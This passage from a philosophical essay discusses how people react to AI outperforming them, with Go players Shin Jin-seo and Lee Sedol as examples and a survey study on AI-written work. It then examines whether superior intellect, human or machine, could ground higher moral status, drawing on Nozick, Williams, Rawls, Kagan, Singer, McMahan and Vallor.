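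Other conditions favoured Shin too. The Chinese site Guancha reports in *Given Two Stones, the World's Top Player Beat AI* (2026) that he had five hours to think in the deciding game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. The organisers had also lowered some settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. The match therefore gives no reason to think humans are catching up. But Morse called Shin's winning margin "absolutely absurd", and the sponsors gave him a luxury car and plan to repeat the match every year. The organisers had adjusted the obstacles until the result was uncertain, as Suits would expect of people designing a game. Players admired Shin for overcoming these obstacles even though everyone knew KataGo was stronger.

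Morse also thinks that Shin was better than KataGo at reading ahead, and that the program's great advantage was judging which positions were good. That is one teacher's opinion, but it reverses the common consolation that machines merely calculate while humans have judgement.

### Lee Sedol

Lee retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. He said then that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". His later interviews show that rank was only part of his complaint.

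In a March 2024 interview in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, Lee Sedol said that he had learned Go as an art in which two people create a masterpiece together, but that learning it from AI felt like looking at an answer sheet. He said that if he were born again he would still learn the game, but might prefer making AI to turning professional. A few months later, he told the *New York Times*, in an interview that appears in The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, "I could no longer enjoy the game." He also worried that people had lost much of their awe at creativity and originality since AI came along.

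Lee gave his fullest explanation in an August interview, *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (Yeon, 2026). He had wanted to advance Go technique and inspire others by showing them a way forward. Once players had to follow AI and try to understand it, he could no longer do that, and the profession lost its meaning for him. He jokingly calls himself the first person to lose his job to AI. Even so, he would play the match again because he considers it an honour to have been AlphaGo's first great opponent, though he wishes he had prepared better.

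So Lee lost something that an ordinary chess player never had. A club player can enjoy a close game without adding to anyone's knowledge of chess. Lee wanted to lead other players to better moves, and AI now does that more effectively. Bradford's account fits his past, since his games were as difficult and skilful after 2016 as before, but it gives him less help in deciding how to spend the rest of his life.

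Other players reacted differently. Lee's older brother, also a professional, was shocked by AlphaGo's victory but still plays and trains with AI. Lee had expected such programs to raise everyone's level and end the dominance of a single champion. In a July 2026 speech reported in *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo* (Jo, 2026), he said that the top players had instead understood and used AI better, and that lower-ranked players now hardly ever beat them. Being outperformed by a machine can evidently make differences between humans matter more.

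Lee also said in July that conviction, philosophy and narrative belong only to humans, a difference claim he did not defend in detail. By October he was starring in a Korean television series called *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*. In it, he tries manual jobs that machines have not yet taken over, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*). Washing windows is useful work, though few people would rank it above championship Go as an achievement.

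### Working after an AI has done the creative part

One player's biography cannot show how most people react. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested a milder version of the problem in nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Participants helped choose a slogan for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone rated the same three slogans, but half read that a marketing professional had written them and half read that AI-powered marketing software had. Participants also rated how meaningful the task was on a seven-point scale, before and after doing it, and could suggest their own slogan at the end.

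The AI label lowered how meaningful people found the task by less than a tenth of a point. The effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the samples from both countries. Doing the task had a much larger effect than the label, at least in the Netherlands, where meaning fell by almost half a point even among people who thought a human had written the slogans.

The effect on effort was larger. About 26 per cent of all participants offered a slogan, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly an eighth. Most of this came from the Dutch sample, where the share fell by more than four points. The American fall was under one point and could easily be chance. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson that found the opposite. People who thought an AI had written a story typed about 19 per cent more words in a later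 transcription task than people who thought a human had. But the typists had already agreed to work in return for the story's ending, whereas the slogans were a free contribution.

These results do not show what happens when a machine outperforms people. Nobody told the participants that the software wrote better slogans than a professional, and they rated the slogans lower when these were labeled as AI-written. If they had cared only about the campaign, their poor opinion of the AI's slogans should have encouraged them to offer better ones. Perhaps some felt less connected to a project that used software for creative work. The researchers collected the data in early 2025, and a short survey cannot measure how someone feels after years of checking a machine's work.

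### Where the comparison with chess fails

Chess and Go competitions protect human achievement by excluding machines, but the ban has to be enforced. In 2020 a South Korean court sentenced two people to a year in prison after a Go player smuggled a camera and an earphone into an official competition and received AI moves from an accomplice, according to the broadcaster KION. The ban makes sense because spectators want to know which person plays better, and they lose nothing if both players miss the best move.

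A hospital can't defend such a ban in the same way. Suppose a machine loses one patient in 100 during an operation and the best human surgeon loses two. If the hospital reserved 1,000 operations for the surgeon, it would preserve an impressive human achievement, but about ten more patients would die. The surgeon's skill still deserves admiration because it is as difficult as ever, but patients have an excellent reason to choose the machine.

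Mathematics can be a contest, like chess, but people also need its results, as they do with surgery. Organisers can hold a theorem-proving contest for humans only, as they do for school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the winners will deserve their medals. But engineers and scientists also use theorems, and mathematicians want to know whether a conjecture is true. Withholding machines' proofs so that humans have to find their own would deprive all these people of answers they want. A mathematician can still work out a known proof for herself, but she can't expect others to wait until she has finished before they use the theorem.

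Polak made a similar objection to Lederman, who had pointed out that nobody gave up the high jump after the aeroplane was invented. Polak replied that people watch the high jump to see a human jump, but want the final product from intellectual work. Lederman answered that a future culture might come to value the human activity more. That is plausible for paintings and perhaps for some mathematics, but not for insulin, which diabetics need whatever their culture values.

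Some needs are harder to separate from the person who meets them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that loving parents might one day hand over child-rearing to robots that teach better and never lose patience, because insisting on doing it themselves would be selfish. Lederman is not sure, because he thinks many acts of care meet only small needs, and the value of looking after each other might outweigh the harm of doing it less well. If a father reads a bedtime story badly, his daughter may miss some of the plot, but she still gets an evening with her father, which a better reader could not give her.

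## Whether superior intellect can justify higher moral status

People may lose esteem when animals or machines outperform them, but this threatens their moral status only if that status depends on intellect. People often defend eating pigs or testing drugs on mice by pointing out that humans are much more intelligent. If that is a good defence, a being far more intelligent than humans could use it to justify treating humans the same way.

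### The argument from superior beings

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from that book, describes a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows people to harm an animal if the total benefit is greater than the harm, but not to sacrifice a human for the benefit of others. Nozick thought this gave animals too little, because it seems to rule out causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering.

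A few pages later in the book, Nozick described three levels of moral status. Beings at the top level may not be sacrificed for anyone else's sake. Those at the middle level may be sacrificed, but only for beings at a higher level. Those at the bottom level may also be sacrificed for others at their own level. People usually put humans at the top and animals at the bottom, but Nozick wondered whether humans might belong in the middle.

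Ordinary moral experience can't settle this, because as long as humans never meet a higher being, both placements forbid sacrificing a human in every real case. People's conviction that human rights are absolute is therefore poor evidence of what a higher being would owe them.

Nozick imagined visitors from another planet who go through every stage of moral development that humans do, and then fourteen more. They report that, once mature, they can see it is permissible to sacrifice humans to preserve their own higher capacities, but they cannot explain why in terms humans would understand. He added that a later stage is not always better, since senility also comes only after earlier stages.

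The reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. Humans' interests count for more than dogs' interests because humans are more intelligent.
2. Some being could exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed dogs.
3. So that being's interests would count for more than humans' interests.

The argument tests whether someone's beliefs are consistent, but as Nozick said of such arguments, it does not establish which belief to change. Someone could accept the conclusion, give up the idea that intelligence justifies ranking humans above dogs, or say that extra intelligence stops mattering once a being has enough.

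In *The Human Prejudice*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a version of the argument in which cleverer visitors claim the right to eat humans. He replies that the meat-eater's point may be how little a pig understands in absolute terms, rather than how much less it understands than a human. The visitors' arrival would not reduce what humans understand, so on this view it would not make eating humans acceptable.

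### A dog, a human and an AI

Williams's reply relies on a *threshold view*, on which all beings above a certain level of capacity have equal moral status. The alternative is a *scalar view*, on which moral status rises with a being's mental capacities. Suppose we could score those capacities, and a dog scored 20, a human 100 and a future AI 1,000. Suppose also that all three can feel pain, which is a large assumption about the AI. The table shows how much the same pain would count in each, with the human's pain set at 1.

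| Rule | Dog (20) | Human (100) | AI (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight proportional to the score | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| Weight proportional to the logarithm of the score | 0.65 | 1 | 1.5 |
| One threshold, at 50 | less than 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thresholds at 50 and 500 | less than 1 | 1 | more than 1 |
| Equal weight for equal interests | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows show scalar views. If weight is proportional to the score, sparing one human some pain is as good as sparing five dogs the same pain, and sparing one AI that pain is as good as sparing ten humans. An AI's pain would count twice as much as a human's even if it were a fifth as bad.

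A gentler curve, such as the logarithm, cuts the AI's advantage from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.5, but it also brings the dog much closer to the human. Someone who wants humans to be far above dogs and level with the AI needs a curve that climbs steeply up to 100 and then goes flat. Such a curve is mathematically possible, but they would have to explain why it flattens where humans happen to be.

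A single threshold at 50 gives the human and the AI the same moral status but doesn't settle how much less the dog counts. Lowering the threshold to 10 would include the dog. Adding another threshold at 500 would place the AI above the human, so this view keeps humans from ranking below superior beings only if there is no threshold above the human level.

Scalar views also have trouble with differences among people. If one person scores 95 and another 105, the proportional rule gives the second person's pain about a tenth more weight.

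### Whether enough is enough

Christiano (2014) calls this problem the "status trilemma". People want to say three things that cannot all be true: that persons have their moral status because of the extent to which they have certain traits, that they have those traits to different degrees, and that they all have the same status.

The best-known solution is in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), where the American philosopher John Rawls bases equality on what he calls a *range property*. His example is being inside a circle. Some points in a circle are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls thought that people are equal in a similar way. They are entitled to justice if they have, at least to a minimum degree, the capacity to have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice, and having more of this capacity does not entitle them to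 anything extra.

Rawls therefore rejects the idea that status depends on how much of a trait someone has. But why should reaching a threshold matter so much when exceeding it does not matter at all? Some thresholds can be justified by their purpose. Everyone who passes a driving test gets the same right to use the road, although some drive much better than others, because the test exists to keep roads safe and good enough drivers do that. Rawls can give a similar answer. He held that those who can give justice are owed it, and keeping fair terms with other people takes a reasonable grasp of fairness but not genius.

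On this view, an AI with its own conception of the good and a sense of justice would be owed justice as an equal, and its greater intellect would not give it higher moral status. Dogs would not be owed justice. Rawls thought cruelty to them was wrong but outside the scope of his theory. He included infants because they will normally develop the two capacities, and admitted that people who permanently lack them might be a difficulty.

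Others have extended Rawls's own method to animals. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. Animals cannot choose principles, but the choice can still affect their interests. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* argues that there is no reason in principle not to extend Rawls's device to cover those interests.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan considered whether there could be a moral status higher than personhood, in case biotechnology made some people far more capable than the rest. He tentatively concluded that there could not, so people might become much cleverer and stronger but could not raise their moral status. A person already has the strongest sort of protection, and it is unclear what more a super-person could have.

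One critic replied that if a higher status existed, we should expect humans to be unable to describe it. A mouse cannot describe what makes someone a person, so human inability to describe a status above personhood is weak evidence against it. The reply has some force, but anyone claiming superiority could use it to deflect criticism, including Nozick's visitors. Humans can admit that a higher status is possible without accepting a stranger's claim about who has it.

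Another critic argued that anyone who accepts a threshold between animals and persons should accept a second one above persons. He preferred to drop levels of status and base differences in treatment on differences in interests. No AI could then outrank humans, but humans would also lose their rank above other sentient animals.

### Kagan's case for a hierarchy

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, accepts a ranking of moral status that other people try to avoid. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he argues that the features behind moral standing come in degrees, and that without some special explanation we should expect a being with more of them to count for more. People have more of these features than dogs, and dogs have more than fish, so on his view the same pain matters more in a person than in a dog, and more in a dog than in a fish.

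Kagan sees three troubling consequences. First, superior beings could have a higher status than humans, which he finds humbling but not unacceptable. Second, humans with very severe cognitive impairments would count for less than other people, which he thinks most of us will find hard to accept at first. Third, ordinary adults would differ slightly in status because their mental capacities differ.

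He is not very worried by these small differences, because they are trivial compared with the gap between a person and a fly. For readers who are, he suggests a way to make ordinary adults exactly equal: judge moral rules partly by how well real people could follow them. A rule with a hundred levels of status would work badly because people would constantly put someone at the wrong level. The best rules would probably have no more than about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults in the same one.

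This *limited hierarchy* normally assigns animals a level by species or broader group, with exceptions for individuals who clearly differ from their kind. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and starts writing poetry and discussing its plans for the summer. It would still be a dog, but it should have the same status as a person.

The solution makes human equality depend partly on human ignorance. Kagan concedes that there could be more levels if people were better at judging capacities than he thinks they are. Suppose an AI could measure everyone's capacities accurately and remind each of us how much weight to give each person. The risk of putting someone at the wrong level would then be a much weaker reason for treating people as equals. Kagan could answer that people would still find such rules impossible to live by, but someone who believes in equality probably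 doesn't think it depends on that.

Others doubt the case for a hierarchy. Kagan relies on the claim that only a hierarchical theory gives acceptable answers to a range of moral questions. Sebo (2019) praises the book in which Kagan develops his view but thinks its appeals to intuitions about simple, idealised cases limit how persuasive it is. The philosopher Harry Lloyd argues that people's intuitions support the view less than they first seem to. These objections are serious because a habit of favouring humans could produce the intuitions Kagan uses to defend ranking humans higher.

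A hierarchy of moral status does not justify how people now treat animals, which Kagan calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions." He thinks animals count for far more than people usually admit. A superior being that treated humans as Kagan thinks people should treat animals would still give them real protection, so they would have less to fear from it than from one that treated them as people actually treat pigs.

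Kagan's groups are also hard to apply to AI. You can infer roughly what an animal's mind is like if you know it is a rabbit, but you can infer almost nothing about a system from the fact that it is a computer program. Two programs from the same company can differ enormously, and an update can quickly change either one. Someone would have to judge AI systems one at a time, which Kagan thinks people do badly even with animals.

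### Newton, and humans with lesser capacities

In February 1809 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who had sent him a book on the literature of Black writers. Jefferson had earlier expressed doubts about Black people's intellectual abilities. He now said he wished to see those doubts refuted, but that whatever Black people's talent, "it is no measure of their rights". He explained that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make Newton "lord of the person or property of others" (*Letter to Henri Grégoire*).

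Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people and did not live by this principle. He was also less open to persuasion than he sounded. Eight months later, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, he rejected Grégoire's case that race has no bearing on intelligence. But the principle doesn't depend on his character or on who was right about talent. If rights do not depend on intellect, people can claim them without first proving anything about their intelligence.

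Peter Singer quotes the remark about Newton in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and extends it to other species. He defends *equal consideration of interests*, which means giving similar interests the same weight whoever has them. This can still call for different treatment, since a pig has no interest in voting, and a slap that would hurt a baby badly might hardly bother a horse. But if a harder blow hurt the horse as much as the slap hurt the baby, the horse's pain would count just as much.

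Newton's example alone is not enough for Singer to include the horse. Rawls could also say that Newton had no more rights than his neighbours, because all of them were inside the circle. Singer also needs an example of someone whose intellect is well below the normal human level but who still counts fully.

Some humans have mental capacities no greater than a dog's or a pig's. If humans count for more because of their intellect, these humans should count for no more than those animals. Hardly anyone believes that. So either intellect is not what gives humans their status, or most people are wrong about some humans. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explains that the philosophers who introduced this argument took the common belief about these humans as given and used it to argue that animals deserve a higher status than most people grant them.

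The argument can't guarantee that result, because someone can also restore consistency in the opposite direction, as Kagan partly does. The philosopher Eva Kittay has also questioned what it means to suppose that such human beings exist. Her challenge matters in practice because it is as easy to underestimate a person who cannot speak as an animal that cannot.

On Singer's view, an AI's intellect would not make its pain count for more than a human's or a hen's. But Singer thinks that killing a self-aware being that can think about its future is more serious than killing one that cannot, so destroying a sentient and self-aware machine might be very wrong. His view also implies that killing a human who lacks self-awareness, such as a newborn, is less serious in itself, and many people reject his view for that reason.

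Equal consideration does not guarantee that humans would do well alongside sentient machines either. Nozick objected that utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total happiness, would require sacrificing everyone to a "utility monster", a being that gains more from each sacrifice than its victims lose. A machine with pleasures a thousand times as intense as ours might be such a monster. It would need strong feelings but not much intelligence.

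### Belonging to a kind

Many people would reply that a severely impaired human is still human, and that humans are rational beings by nature even if some can't reason. On this view, a being's status comes from what is normal for its kind. Singer's *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) notes that defenders of natural law ethics, which bases morality on human nature, commonly hold such a view.

This protects every human, but it repeats the problem of the chess champion by basing one individual's status on what others can do. If kind is all that counts, it also gives the wrong answer about Kagan's golden retriever, since dogs do not normally write poetry. Its defenders can avoid this by saying that belonging to a rational kind is enough for full status but not necessary for it. An AI is harder to place, because nobody knows what its kind would be. The same system is a computer program, a neural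 network and a language model, and what is normal differs for each.

People's responses to fictional aliens suggest that they do not care only about species. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* reports that Kagan discussed Superman in a lecture. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he isn't human, so Kagan concluded that people are really "personists", who give a higher status to persons, meaning beings that are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* makes a similar point with the film *E.T.*, whose hero is homesick and has more compassion for other species than most humans do.

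But the conclusion about what people really believe is too strong. Most of the adults in Caviola and colleagues' experiments would save an ordinary human before a cleverer chimpanzee, so species seems to matter to them too. Superman also looks human and rescues people, which may also raise his moral status in their eyes.

Personism still has to account for humans who aren't persons. Kagan proposed *modal personism*, the view that it matters morally whether a being *could have been* a person. A woman with severe brain damage from birth would have been a person if her early development had gone normally, but a dog could never have been one. On this view, she therefore has a somewhat higher status than a dog with similar capacities. This improves on the appeal to kinds because it relies on a fact about her rather than on other people's talents.

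McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, calls Kagan's arguments the best defence so far of the moral significance of belonging to the human species, but is not persuaded. He doubts that some of these humans could have been persons. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so an infant born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness was never one of us and could not have become one. He also thinks someone conceived without the genes for a normal brain could not have been a person, because anyone with those genes would have been a different individual. This objection depends on his theory of personal identity, which he admits is controversial.

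McMahan also objects that Kagan's definition covers those who could have been persons but no longer can, and leaves out those who still might become persons. That would tend to rank an infant who will never be conscious above a healthy newborn, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. But if Kagan includes potential persons, the interests of a late foetus could count for more than those of a severely impaired adult. McMahan also imagines inserting genes that make a dog's brain grow over several years until the dog is a person. If that is possible, dogs are potential persons too, and the theory no longer sets humans apart.

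Computer programs make the difficulty worse. A developer can retrain or enlarge almost any program, so if machines can be persons at all, many simple programs might count as things that could have been persons. Kagan could reply that a program altered that much would be a different program. He would then need to explain when a program remains the same after an update, and there is no agreed answer to that question.

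### Loyalty to one's own species

Williams defended putting humans first without claiming that they are better at anything. He thought it made no sense to ask how important humans are to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Humans are important to us, and he saw nothing surprising in that. Someone who hears that human beings are in a burning building wants to save them without first asking how well they reason.

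Critics compare favoring humans to racism, but Williams saw a difference. Racists who had to justify themselves rarely said just "because he's white". They made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. For most people, "it's a human being" is already a reason, without any claim about superior ability. He added that a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because the others can speak for themselves. With animals, that is the only possible question, since they can't ask for or understand a justification.

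Williams also attacked the ideal of an impartial observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. He thought that anyone who felt all of it, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. This point is weaker about ethics than about psychology, because someone can try to be fair to two patients without feeling the pain of either.

Williams's last example is a visit from benevolent aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultures. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. He thought the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea people already have, "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species", and he ended by asking readers which side they were on.

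Singer replied in 2009 that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. Williams had already granted that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, but he gives no way to tell a decent loyalty from a bad one. Parents may feed their own children first but not steal food from the children next door, and most of what critics of speciesism object to is closer to stealing. Williams accepted that these critics are often right about particular policies toward animals, and he regarded concern for animals as part of being humane.

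Loyalty of this kind would survive any defeat by a machine, because people stay loyal to a team when it loses. But it would also let machines favour machines, as would the common view that every species should put its own members first. Williams wrote that humans do not have to deal with any creature that can answer back in an argument, but this claim about animals does not carry over to machines. A language model can produce such an answer, and if there were someone behind it, we would have to ask more than how we should treat it.

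### Dignity without achievement

The Catholic Church also separates human worth from human skill. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, warns against valuing people for the work they can do. It says a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and remains intact in people who cannot use their abilities, such as those who are unconscious.

In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned that the race to build AI could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power and turns people into data points, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements" and any technical simulation, because God calls them to a life of relationship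 and self-giving.

Someone who does not believe in God has no reason to accept this account's basis for human dignity. The account also leaves the moral status of everything else to be settled separately. Catholic teaching lets people use animals for food and clothing but condemns making them suffer needlessly, so it allows that a creature without this dignity can matter. A believer who became convinced that a machine could suffer might reason the same way about the machine.

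Schneider, in *Humanity without superiority*, finds it strange that Christians ever tied human value to superiority, when their ideal human is a suffering servant. Augustine warned Christians not to stake their faith on a favourite reading of scripture that a new discovery might disprove, and Schneider sees the same risk in staking human worth on language or mathematics. Following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, he adds that colonial societies used such standards to treat some humans as less than human.

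Schneider mentions other traditions, such as a Confucian one that finds human value in roles and relationships. His own answer is that "we have value because we have value to ourselves", and that no machine can take this away. This claim is modest, which probably makes it easier to defend. But a hen's life also seems to matter to the hen, so his answer supports human worth but not human privilege over animals. Schneider would accept this limit, since he calls exceptionalism "a much more dangerous game".

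### What "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks people concede too much when they call AI superhuman. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she recalls challenging the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asked how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be more than human just because it solves problems faster. He replied by asking whether she thought her brain was not a machine.

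Vallor can accept that brains might be a kind of computer, but she objects to treating everything people do as a task. Someone who plays with their child is not looking for the most efficient solution to a problem. She points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. In her view, Superman counts as superhuman because he also loves, grieves and doubts. Flying isn't enough, since a rocket can fly too. She also complains that OpenAI has moved the goalposts for artificial general intelligence by defining it as outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". Such complaints are usually about making the standard harder for machines to meet, but she thinks this change makes it easier.

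Vallor is right that beating humans at many tasks does not make something better than a human overall. Whether a machine also lacks everything else humans have is a separate question. She says flatly that an AI tool is "dark inside", and much of her argument depends on this. If a machine did feel joy and grief, her own account of Superman would give it a claim to be called "superhuman". Animals do better than machines on her account. A dog lacks many of AI's skills, but it can be frightened or pleased, and those feelings are among the things she says AI lacks.

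### What a proof shows about moral status

None of these philosophers bases moral status on skill at proving theorems. Singer bases it on the capacity to suffer, and Rawls on having a conception of the good and a sense of justice. Kagan compares whole minds, including their emotional lives and their capacity to act for themselves. Nozick asked why a high IQ should limit what others may do to someone, and found no convincing link. He conjectured that the ability to shape one's life by an overall plan matters more, because it lets a life have meaning.

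A proof is some evidence of reasoning, which is part of what Kagan and Rawls have in mind. But it doesn't show that whoever produced it wants anything or minds what happens to them. If a system has no interests, there is nothing to give moral weight to. In the example above, the proportional scalar view gave the AI's pain ten times the weight of a human's, but that extra weight makes no difference if the AI feels no pain.

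Some philosophers think that a being could have interests without feelings if it pursued goals of its own. On this view, an AI agent that works for days toward a goal would have a better claim to moral status than a program that only checks proofs, even if the program was better at mathematics. It is hard to say when a goal is the agent's own and not just an instruction from its user. Legal personhood does not help, since a corporation can have it without feeling or wanting anything.

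The choice between these views already matters because we don't know whether AIs can feel. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI scoring 1,000 can feel pain. On the proportional view, its expected weight is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, while a dog that certainly feels pain has a weight of 0.2. If equal pains count equally, as Singer holds, the AI's expected weight is 0.05 and the dog's is 1. Someone who ranks beings by intellect should therefore put this AI ahead of the dog, even though it probably can't feel pain.
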